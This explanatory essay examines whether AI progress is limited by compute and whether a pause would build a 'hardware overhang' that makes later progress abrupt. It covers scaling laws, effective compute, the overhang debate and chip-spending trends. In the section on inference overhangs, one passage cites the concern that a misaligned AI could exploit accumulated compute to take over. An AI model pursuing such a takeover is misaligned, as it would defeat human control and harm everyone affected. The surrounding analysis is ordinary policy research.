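# Whether AI progress is limited by compute, and whether a pause would make later progress more abrupt

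## What drives AI progress, and what it means to be limited by compute

Current artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs that learn from examples, and their abilities depend heavily on how much calculation goes into the learning. Researchers call this calculation compute, and measure it in arithmetic operations or in hours of use of a specialised chip. The world's stock of these chips keeps growing. Some people oppose a pause in AI development because they expect computing power to accumulate during the pause and capabilities to jump when it ends. Others doubt that compute limits AI progress enough to cause such a jump. The disagreement is hard to settle because people mean different things by "limited by compute".

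### The inputs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by an international group of experts, identifies compute, algorithms and data as the inputs to progress at the frontier. "Algorithms" here means both the design of a model and the procedure that trains it. Data means the text, images and other material the model learns from, including practice problems whose answers a computer can check. All three inputs depend on money and research labour. Money buys the chips, and the report estimates that the largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone. Researchers find the algorithms and prepare much of the data.

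The inputs to AI progress overlap, and data is especially hard to classify. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) distinguishes between two kinds of data work. Writing a better filter for web text is much like algorithmic research, since it produces a small amount of code that improves every later training run. Paying large numbers of people to write practice problems is more like buying chips, since a company with money can keep accumulating problems, and they can't be summed up in a single idea.

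### Three uses of compute

An AI company uses compute to train the models it releases, to run experiments, and to run finished models for users (inference). Training the released models accounts for a small part of research and development spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to trial runs at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. The final run's share of the arithmetic is probably higher than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a big training run does.

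Experiments use so much compute because small tests are unreliable. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that help a small model but fail in a large one. Even an idea that a researcher develops in an afternoon can therefore take a great deal of chip time to test.

Inference now uses about as much compute as research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between them in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Most recent talk of a shortage concerns inference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4 times a year while demand is growing roughly 10 times, though the demand figure rests on rough proxies. Axios' *AI's compute wars*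 (2026) likewise reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion in capital spending that year.

A headline about scarce compute is weak evidence that chips are what limits the next model. Around the release of GPT-5 in 2025, chips for training seem to have been plentiful. Epoch AI found that growth in the size of training runs had slowed while companies kept building data centres, which left more compute available relative to the size of a run. Training, research and serving customers do still compete for compute, since many of the same chips can be used for any of them, and a company that uses more chips to serve paying customers has fewer left for its researchers.

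### Why each further gain needs a multiple of compute

The link between compute and performance has a simple approximate form, known as a scaling law:

error = floor + k × C^(−γ)

C is the training compute, and k and γ (gamma) are positive numbers that researchers fit to the results of training runs. For a language model, "error" measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. No amount of compute removes the floor. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, which is that the floor exists because language is unpredictable, and even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will pick.

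Multiplying compute C by a factor m multiplies the part of the error above the floor by m^(−γ), whatever C was to begin with. If γ = 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling compute removes about 3.4% of this excess error, and a tenfold increase removes about 11%. Halving the excess error takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

Real language models also improve only slightly with large increases in compute. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) reports that a hundredfold increase lowers a language model's error by only about 0.5 nats, a logarithmic unit. This means that the probability the model typically gives to the correct next piece of text rises by about 65%.

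The same number of extra chips matters less as the stock grows. Going from one thousand chips to two thousand does as much, proportionally, as going from one million to two million. A company that added a fixed number every year would gain less each year, so steady improvement from compute alone requires multiplying the number of chips by a steady factor. This is why people in the field measure compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

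The formula also assumes that the amount of training data grows with compute. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses a standard approximation: a training run's compute is six times the number of model parameters times the number of pieces of text the model reads. The fits reported in *Fast and Simplex* suggest that the best way to use more compute is to increase both numbers at about the same rate, so a hundred times the compute calls for a model about ten times as large and about ten times as much text. A company that has enough chips but too little text will see less improvement than the formula predicts.

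The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warns that they are observed regularities and may fail beyond the range that anyone has tried. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local model because its exponent can differ between regimes. Lower prediction error also does not necessarily make a model more useful. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though, as the safety report notes, its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

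### Effective compute

Better algorithms can substitute for more chips, up to a point, so it helps to measure both on one scale. The usual measure is effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods and data. The gain is measured relative to a starting date. For example, if today's methods need a third of the compute that methods from a year ago needed to reach the same capability, algorithms have become 3 times as efficient since then.

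Suppose that over the same year a company also uses 4 times as much compute in its largest training run. Its effective compute has then grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. In orders of magnitude, that is 0.60 from chips plus 0.48 from algorithms, or 1.08 in total. A company using last year's methods would have needed 12 times last year's compute to match the new model.

Effective compute can rise while raw compute falls. For example, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less raw compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests.

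The measure misleads in some places. Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one, lets a company reach an existing level of ability with far less compute, so the measure can count it as a huge gain in efficiency. Epoch AI points out that distillation does not let anyone reach a higher level with the compute they have, because the large model had to exist first. Redwood Research adds that gains differ a great deal between subjects, with competition mathematics and programming far ahead of most others, so a single number for "algorithms" averages very unequal gains. The measure is still the best common scale available for comparing progress from chips with progress from algorithms.

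### A test for a compute constraint

AI is compute-constrained if doubling compute would speed up progress much more than doubling the number of equally good researchers, with everything else held fixed in each case. For example, AI would be compute-constrained if doubling compute raised the pace of progress by 50% and doubling researchers raised it by 5%, but not if each raised it by 25%. Every AI company would like more chips, but that alone doesn't make AI compute-constrained.

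Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, offer a picture of what a constraint looks like. Wheat needs land and water. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows very little, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps, because land has become the limit. The effect of losing an input can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of gaining more of it. (They doubt that AI research is so finely balanced, given how much compute per researcher has changed since 2012.)

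Doubling an input is also different from spending one more dollar on it. A company that divides its budget sensibly gets about the same benefit from the last dollar it spends on chips as from the last dollar it spends on staff. If it spends five times as much on chips as on staff, a 1% increase in chips will then do about five times as much as a 1% increase in staff. The company would pass the test for a compute constraint even though its budget was well divided and its researchers were important.

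Nobody can run the test on the whole field, so the nearest substitute is a survey from the autumn of 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers to estimate how much AI progress would have been lost over the previous decade if only half as much of an input had been available. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. The differences were modest, which Grace and colleagues took as evidence against the common view that cheaper computing matters far more than anything else. They also suspected that some people had misread the question, because so many answered 0% or 100%. And the question was about losing inputs, which, as the wheat example shows, can give a different answer from gaining them.

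A smaller study, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), addresses the researchers' half of the test. Its interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would multiply research labour by 900, while compute for experiments would grow only at its recent rate. The employees guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the running time of experiments as the main obstacle. Since 900 is nearly ten doublings, their guesses amount to a 7% to 36% increase in speed for each doubling of labour, if the effect is spread evenly. The low end would be consistent with a field short of compute, the high end much less so, and five people's guesses cannot settle which is right.

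The answer may also differ between groups. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers and found that those who already used a lot of compute worried most about access to it.

Labour and compute have also become harder to separate lately, because researchers now hand much of their programming to AI agents, which run on chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of these agents has recently doubled roughly every month. Doubling compute could therefore double part of the workforce too. To isolate the effect of compute, the test has to hold the number of agents fixed and use the extra chips only for training and experiments.

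### Fast, accelerating and discontinuous

People who worry about sudden progress may mean different things by it. Progress is fast if a lot changes in a year. It accelerates if this year brings more change than last year. It is discontinuous if a measure jumps by an amount that would have taken many years at the earlier rate.

In the worked case above, effective compute grows 12-fold every year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, which is fast but not accelerating on that scale. If the yearly gain rose from 1.08 to 2 and then to 4 orders of magnitude, progress would be accelerating, perhaps alarmingly, but there would still be no jump. A gain of 10.8 orders of magnitude in a single month would be a discontinuity, equal to ten years of growth at the original rate. METR (2025), a research group that tests AI systems, set its threshold for rapid acceleration at more than three times the earlier rate.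 That change would be drastic, but it could still happen gradually.

Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. Twelvefold growth every year is a straight line on a logarithmic scale but an ever steeper curve in raw operations, so two people can read the same figures correctly and still disagree about whether progress is accelerating.

Progress that is smooth on one measure can be abrupt on another. Consider a task of fifty steps that fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 8% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 61%. A test that scores only finished tasks would show almost no progress for a long time and then a surge, even though accuracy per step rose gradually. A change in how people use models can also cause a jump. Models abruptly got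 better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Conversely, a measure can rise smoothly even when the sources of progress shift, as they did when companies turned to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Redwood Research observed that METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete kept rising surprisingly smoothly through that shift.

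Effects on society can be more abrupt than either. According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% to 25% between April and August 2026. The computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling about every nine months, which implies a rise of a little more than a third over four months. Part of the jump in mathematics may reflect new habits of disclosure, and only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Even so, mathematicians would hardly call the change gradual, and they could not have predicted it from chip sales.

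A "pause" can likewise mean a halt to large training runs, research on algorithms, chip production, or the release of new models. Each stops some inputs and lets others keep growing.

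## The argument that pausing AI work makes later progress more abrupt

The worry about pausing grew out of an older question about what happens if computing power gets far ahead of the software that could use it. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) began with several AI researchers' forecast that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. The forecast assumed that hardware would improve until processing power greater than a human brain's was cheap, and that someone would then write human-level AI within about two decades. Critics usually disputed the second step, since people can own a fast computer without knowing how to make it think, and Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

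### Early and smooth, or late and sharp

Sandberg summarised their conference talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). In the first scenario, hardware is the limit, so people build human-level AI as soon as anyone can afford to run it. The first system then takes up nearly all the computing power its makers can get, perhaps a whole national supercomputer, which leaves little for extra copies. Even if the system is good at AI research, the number of copies can grow only as fast as new hardware arrives.

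If software is the limit, researchers have had enough computing power for years but are missing an idea. Hardware keeps improving while they look for it, so whoever finds it can run many copies of the new system at once, or run it very fast. Sandberg called this surplus of computing power a "hardware overhang". Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and the idea comes twenty years after the necessary hardware became affordable. A budget that would have run one system at the start of those twenty years would then run about a thousand.

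Sandberg leaned towards the view that software was limiting AI progress. Hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. Better software often seemed to bring bigger jumps in performance than better hardware did. He suspected that some research steps must happen one after another, so ten thousand people working for a year probably can't match a thousand working for ten.

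This is why the pair found it hard to argue for a late but smooth transition. A smooth transition requires the first human-level system to use almost all the affordable hardware. But if hardware was the only obstacle, the system should have appeared as soon as the hardware did. If it appears decades later, something else delayed it, and hardware accumulated in the meantime.

The argument could fail if hardware stops improving, or if human-level AI needs so much computing power that it arrives late even when hardware is the limiting factor. It could also fail if software improves gradually, so that slightly weaker systems are already using the chips when the human-level one appears. This last possibility matters most today, because companies put new chips to work on existing models about as fast as they can get them. Sandberg himself called the argument general and perhaps not very deep.

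### How it became an argument about pausing

A legally imposed pause could produce the same surplus of computing power that Shulman and Sandberg expected to build up while researchers lacked a necessary idea. By 2023 several people had reached some version of this conclusion, though not all of them were discussing a pause.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to adapt. He added that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and for the takeoff, the move from the first AGI to much more powerful systems, to be slow, partly because an early arrival would mean "less of a compute overhang". But he also suggested that leading developers might at some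 point agree to limit how fast they increase compute for new models.

Readers disagreed about what Altman meant. In the discussion under *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum post that reproduces the passage, one commenter objected that companies could still spend far more on compute, so AGI in the next few years would arrive with a lot of room to scale up. Another thought Altman was comparing that with AGI ten years later, when it might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first commenter replied that "ten years later" could mean ten more years of research or ten years without research followed by a quick finish. Only the second is a pause, and Altman's sentence doesn't distinguish between them.

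Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, defended his early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In a passage quoted in Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), he argued that without RLHF people would have kept underestimating AI, and progress would have been slower at first, with "faster and more abrupt change later" once they saw their mistake. The unused capacity in this case is in existing models rather than in chips.

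Conjecture, an AI safety company, replied that using up an overhang itself speeds up progress. It gave the example of prompting a model to reason step by step, which for a few years was little known outside a small circle around a text game called AI Dungeon. Companies began training models to do it only after it became public. Conjecture thought this delay had slowed progress considerably, and welcomed the slowdown. Christiano and Conjecture could both be right, since using capacity early can make progress smoother and also bring dangerous systems sooner.

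Nora Belrose (2023) applied the idea to a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She observed that most proposals, including the Future of Life Institute's open letter, would stop work on software but let hardware research continue. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, so a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately. Lifting it gradually would help, but the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubted that governments would manage a gradual end, because rivals outside the pause would be catching up and politicians would be in a hurry.

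Her figures make the length of the pause very important, since six months at the same rate adds only about 15% more compute. They count only cheaper hardware and leave out any growth in the number of chips. Her own account of diminishing returns also weakens the conclusion. She argues that progress is gradual by default because returns to compute diminish sharply, but the same would be true after a pause. With the illustrative exponent used earlier, γ = 0.05, sixteen times the compute removes only about 13% of a model's excess error, though that could still matter a great deal on long tasks.

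She also expects a realistic pause to leave out some countries, where capabilities would keep improving somewhat more slowly, so the world's best systems would never stop improving. The countries that paused might see a jump when they resume, but much of it would be catching up with what others had already built.

Jeffrey Heninger stated the argument most clearly in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), although he doubted its conclusion. He imagined a worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities that lasts five years and then ends completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so developers afterwards train systems with far more compute than before, and capabilities rise extremely fast until they return to their old trend. Anyone who expected this might prefer not to pause, and hope that AI "remains compute constrained so progress is as smooth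 as possible". Heninger found no good precedent in other technologies and thought such a rebound plausible but not the most likely outcome.

Leicht (2026) makes a shorter form of the argument in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calling it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume "in a worse position later on". He treats "pacing", or choosing how fast development goes, as a different and more promising idea. Other opponents of a pause have reasons that do not depend on the overhang argument. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Amodei's reasons in that passage are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely.

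### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Hardware improves smoothly.
2. Algorithms improve in jumps.
3. Capability follows whichever input is scarce.
4. A pause stops work on capabilities but does not stop the supply of chips from growing.
5. The pause ends suddenly.
6. Developers quickly regain the lost ground.

The conclusion is that progress after the pause is more abrupt than it would have been without one.

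The first three premises explain why anyone would want AI to stay compute-constrained. In a toy model, hardware and algorithms each have a level, which is how capable a system that input could support if the other were plentiful. Actual capability is the lower of the two levels. If hardware is at level 10 and rises one level a year, while known algorithms could support level 13, capability also rises one level a year, and any new algorithm found in the meantime makes no visible difference.

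Now suppose a pause freezes capability and algorithms for five years while hardware rises to level 15. When the pause ends, capability makes three years' growth in a single step, from 10 to 13. It then stays at 13 because algorithms now limit it. If a year later someone finds an algorithm good enough for level 17, capability jumps again, from 13 to 16, the level hardware has reached by then.

The first jump comes from chips that nobody could use during the pause, and it happens once. The second comes from AI having become limited by algorithms and, unlike the first, requires algorithms to improve in jumps. More jumps like the second could follow until algorithms are again ahead of hardware. Both jumps would probably be less abrupt in practice, because hardware and algorithms can partly replace each other, so progress doesn't depend only on whichever is at the lower level.

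Part of the fourth premise is weak. Heninger pointed out that AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips, so a pause might slow the improvement of both. But some proposals would keep the chips in demand. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies move chips from capabilities research to safety research and to serving customers. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, and the company keeps all its chips.

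### Two kinds of overhang

People use "overhang" for several things. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026), for example, uses it for gaps that open up because models are advancing, which is a separate subject. In the pause debate, the word has two main meanings, which depend on different premises. A training overhang allows a much larger training run than anyone has done. An inference overhang allows many copies of a new system, or faster ones, to run as soon as it exists.

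| Premise | Training overhang | Inference overhang |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware improves smoothly | Needed for smooth progress without a pause | Growth of any kind is enough |
| 2. Algorithms improve in jumps | Not needed | Needed, unless something else makes a new system suddenly worth running in bulk |
| 3. Capability follows the scarce input | Enough that more compute makes better models | Enough that more or faster copies achieve more |
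| 4. Work stops but chips accumulate | Needed | Needed |
| 5. The pause ends suddenly | Needed | Not needed |
| 6. Developers quickly regain lost ground | Needed | Not needed; one powerful new system is enough |

In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if governments suddenly reverse it (or developers evade it) and progress can largely return to where it would have been without it. He thought the claim that slowing AI creates an overhang was "far too strong". A policy that made compute more expensive or slowed the spread of ideas would not create the same overhang. Even a cap on training runs might not make later progress abrupt if it rose gradually.

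It is also doubtful that progress would return to trend after a pause, because developers learn from each large training run how to do the next. Stein-Perlman thought a run of 10^28 operations would go better for a company that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. A company coming out of a pause would have the chips for a larger run but would lack this recent experience.

The training version of the argument doesn't require jumps in algorithms. In the earlier case, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, fourfold from larger runs and threefold from better algorithms, and both grow smoothly. A three-year pause stops algorithmic research and large runs, but the supply of chips keeps growing fast enough to have supported the fourfold yearly increases. When the pause ends, a company can start a run 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as large as its last.

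That is a gain of 1.8 orders of magnitude from a single run, or about twenty months of progress at the old rate of 1.08 a year. It is still well short of the 3.2 orders of magnitude the company would have gained without the pause, because nobody improved the algorithms. On these assumptions, the step is always smaller than the progress the pause prevented, so a short pause can't cause a discontinuity worth many years. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (Hadshar and Lintz, 2023) also treats a moratorium on large runs as leading directly to a larger overhang.

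Belrose's argument doesn't depend on algorithms improving in jumps either, since she expects gradual progress by default. Evidence that algorithms improve smoothly would therefore not refute her argument, but it would count against the further claim that progress keeps coming in jumps long after the pause.

The inference version is closer to the 2010 talk. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. The hardware can already be in use, as long as its owners can switch it to the new system. In another passage that Conjecture quotes, the safety researcher Rohin Shah similarly argued that if AI is slowed down, more compute and more efficient algorithms would both make it easier for a later misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, to take over.

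Ending the pause gradually does little about this kind of overhang. Chips that accumulated over ten years remain available whether governments relax the rules over another five or someone breaks them. Any sudden change has to come from the new system. If each system is only slightly better than the last, the chips are already running something nearly as good, and switching them over changes little. This is why jumps in algorithms matter more to the inference version of the argument. Crossing a threshold could have the same effect as a jump, for example if systems abruptly became reliable enough to work without supervision.

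The surplus is large even without a pause. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post estimated that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run a copy on about 8, so the training chips could run more than a thousand copies. The ratio grows with model size. Tripling the size multiplies the compute needed for training by about nine, because the amount of training text grows too, but multiplies the compute needed to run each copy by only three.

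A pause would increase the number of copies further, but how much depends on what developers do with the extra chips. If they build the same system they would have built earlier, they can run a hundred times as many copies on a hundred times the chips. If they instead train a model ten times as large, each copy needs about ten times the hardware, so they can run only ten times as many. Using the training overhang therefore uses up some of the inference overhang, and adding together the worst case of each would exaggerate the danger.

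### Warning of an overhang while buying chips

Trying to expand the supply of chips seems inconsistent with warning about a compute overhang. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, an essay published the next day, argued that this contradicted his case for building AGI soon, which was that doing so would avoid an overhang. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by a commenter under the essay, went further. He wrote that the plan invalidated OpenAI's whole justification for its strategy, because nobody can multiply investment in hardware and also cite the danger of an overhang as a reason to hurry.

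The essay's author later added in the comments on the LessWrong copy that OpenAI had secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. The charge therefore still applies without the $7 trillion plan, which the author never expected to succeed.

The best reply came from another commenter there, who distinguished chips in use from idle chips. If every new chip goes straight into AI work, developers see the results as they scale up and can correct mistakes along the way. The danger comes from a large stock of powerful chips that nobody uses for advanced AI until someone discovers how. On this view, a company that buys chips and uses them immediately is preventing an overhang.

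An opponent in the same discussion answered that if people fear an abundance of chips, the obvious remedy is to make fewer. He also pointed out that if everyone on Earth slept for twenty years and then resumed work, AI would arrive twenty years later but just as gradually. Delay makes progress more abrupt only if chips accumulate while AI research stands still. A person who wants a slow takeoff should therefore be reluctant to relieve a chip shortage.

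The reply works fairly well for the training version, because a company that already trains on most of its chips cannot suddenly do a run many times larger. It works much less well for the inference version, because chips that now serve customers can later run copies of a more powerful system. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* also suggests this. The model has separate overhangs for investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and shrinking one enlarges the others. If powerful AI comes soon, higher investment can greatly increase the maximum speed of takeoff, partly because more AI researchers can run at the start.

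Altman could still be right that a pause would be worse than steady development, even if his company's purchases add to the danger. But the inference version of the argument is at least as good a reason to slow chip production as to keep training models. In 2010, Sandberg mentioned slowing hardware progress as a possible precaution, then asked who would want to do it.

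## How steadily computing power has grown, and whether it still limits AI

The argument against pausing rests on the premise that hardware improves smoothly. Chips do improve smoothly over a decade, but the size of a training run also depends on how many chips a company can afford and how long it runs them, and those have changed less evenly.

### What has made training runs larger

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. This growth is the product of changes in daily spending on training, computing power per dollar, and the length of training runs.

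The cost of a training run has risen about 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI found that runs have lengthened about 1.4 times a year since 2020, so spending per day of training has grown about 2.5 times a year. A dollar has also bought about 1.49 times as much computing power each year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that the computing power used in a training run has grown about 5.2 times a year (2.5 × 1.4 × 1.49), close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured directly.

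| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth (in orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per day of training | about 2.5× | 56% |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49× | 24% |
| Length of the run | 1.4× | 20% |

The shares are approximate because the rates cover different periods. In 2025, Redwood Research used somewhat different figures, 2.6 for spending and 1.35 for computing power per dollar, but these give almost the same total once longer runs are included.

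Counting chips leads to a similar conclusion, that better chips supplied only about half of the growth in the leading AI supercomputers' performance between 2019 and 2025. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces Epoch AI's finding that the number of chips in these machines grew 1.6-fold each year, as did the performance of each chip. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues examined 500 AI supercomputers in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found that performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power needs doubled every year.

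The evidence is weakest for the past eighteen months, because the leading companies have published little about their training runs since early 2025. The largest run with a public estimate is still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the trend has continued, someone should have done a run almost ten times as large by now, but outsiders can't confirm it.

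### Chips, money and buildings

The computing power a dollar buys seems to have grown very steadily. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing power. That is growth of 49% a year over nine years, the same as the average since 2023.

The improvement is much less regular from one year to the next. Between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024, computing power per dollar rose at only 6% a year. It then grew at a rate close to doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell. Most of the improvement comes when a new generation arrives, so the premise that hardware improves smoothly holds fairly well over five or ten years but poorly over a one-year pause.

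Spending has grown even more unevenly. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly purchases rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $16 billion in the fourth, then grew by a factor of about 2.5 over 2024 and 1.6 over 2025. The surge in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year in 2023, and nearly all of that growth came from extra spending, because a dollar bought hardly any more computing power than before. Since 2024, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

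Individual suppliers' shipments and customers' spending can change faster than the market as a whole. Broadcom, which produces Google's specialised AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending rose by about 77% in that quarter, whereas fourfold annual growth averages about 41% a quarter.

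Companies also add capacity in large blocks because they have to build data centres to house it. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build and provides no computing power until its first hall opens.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers a way to judge whether steps like these amount to discontinuities. It extends the earlier trend to the date of an advance, compares the result with what actually happened, and asks how many years of earlier progress the difference represents. For a quantity that grows by a constant factor each year, this is

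size in years = log(actual ÷ expected) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

In 2007, computer chess improved in one step by as much as it would have in a little more than five years at its earlier rate. Jumps of more than ten years seem rare in any technology. AI Impacts had verified about five such jumps, not counting cases in which a new measure rises from zero because the thing it counts has just been invented.

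The record for the largest AI data centre makes a good test, since it should show steps if anything does. Epoch AI measures each site by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would have the same computing power, and finds that the record has grown about 3.3 times a year since August 2024. The largest step so far came in February 2025, when xAI's Colossus 1 site went from about 100,000 H100 equivalents to 200,000. The previous record was five and a half months old, so growth at 3.3 times a year would already have led people to expect about 173,000. The excess is worth about 0.12 years, or six weeks. (This uses the rate for the whole period, because the record before 2025 is too short to give a separate one.)

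The next step will be larger. Colossus 2, another site in Memphis, now has about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI expects no site to be much bigger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then reach about 3.7 million by January 2028. At the usual rate, growing from 1.5 to 3.7 million would take about nine months.

Whether Hyperion would count as a discontinuity depends on which trend one extends. It would only return the record to the older trend, so measured against that trend there is no jump. If one extends the flat stretch before Hyperion instead, the expected growth is zero, and any increase would equal infinitely many years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts leaves the choice of trend to judgement. Progress after a pause raises the same difficulty, because a rapid return to the old trend is an enormous jump if the pause counts as part of the trend and no jump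 otherwise.

Measuring discontinuities in years also makes large ones nearly impossible in anything that grows this fast. A ten-year jump would require a data centre more than 150,000 times the expected size. The 2023 surge in chip sales was far smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold that year and then grew about 70% a year. At the later rate, fourfold growth takes about 2.6 years, so the surge put sales somewhat more than a year and a half ahead of that trend. It was probably the sharpest recent jump in the supply of compute, and it came from a change in what people were willing to pay.

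### How long the growth can last

Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in compute. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worth it, because methods and chips keep improving during the run, and expects runs for the largest models to reach that length around 2027. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the methods available at the start of a nine-month run need more than twice as much compute as those available at the end. If runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.7 times a year at the rates in the table, instead of 5.2. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, though that would cost more.

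A leading AI company can increase its compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute, and the five developers with the most probably used less than half. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the world's stock kept tripling each year, and the two companies started with 20% of it and grew at OpenAI's pace, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

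Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, starting from about $1 trillion. It thinks this is feasible only if AI has already begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Redwood Research also expected a slowdown by about 2029, partly because AI chips already used around 15% of the world's chip-making capacity in 2025, which left room for only a few more doublings. It guessed that AI progress would slow two or three years after compute growth did.

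Anthropic's planned data-centre capacity grows by a smaller factor each year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts it at 1.4 gigawatts for 2025, 5 for 2026, 9.5 for 2027 and over 15 for 2028, which is growth by a factor of 3.6, then 1.9, then about 1.6. The company may well sign more contracts, and newer chips do more computation per watt. But if growth does slow, fewer chips would accumulate, relative to the existing stock, during a pause that began in 2029 than during an equally long one that began now.

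### Why a large bill does not prove a shortage

AI companies spend so much on chips that it can seem certain that compute limits their progress. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to the prospectus it published before selling shares to the public (Forlini, 2026). Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, and the company wrote in the prospectus that developing its models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute".

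None of this proves that compute is the scarcest input. An airline spends a great deal on fuel, but more fuel would not bring it more passengers. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a little over twice the $5.6 billion it spent on compute. At that return, a company would buy many chips even if the supply were unlimited.

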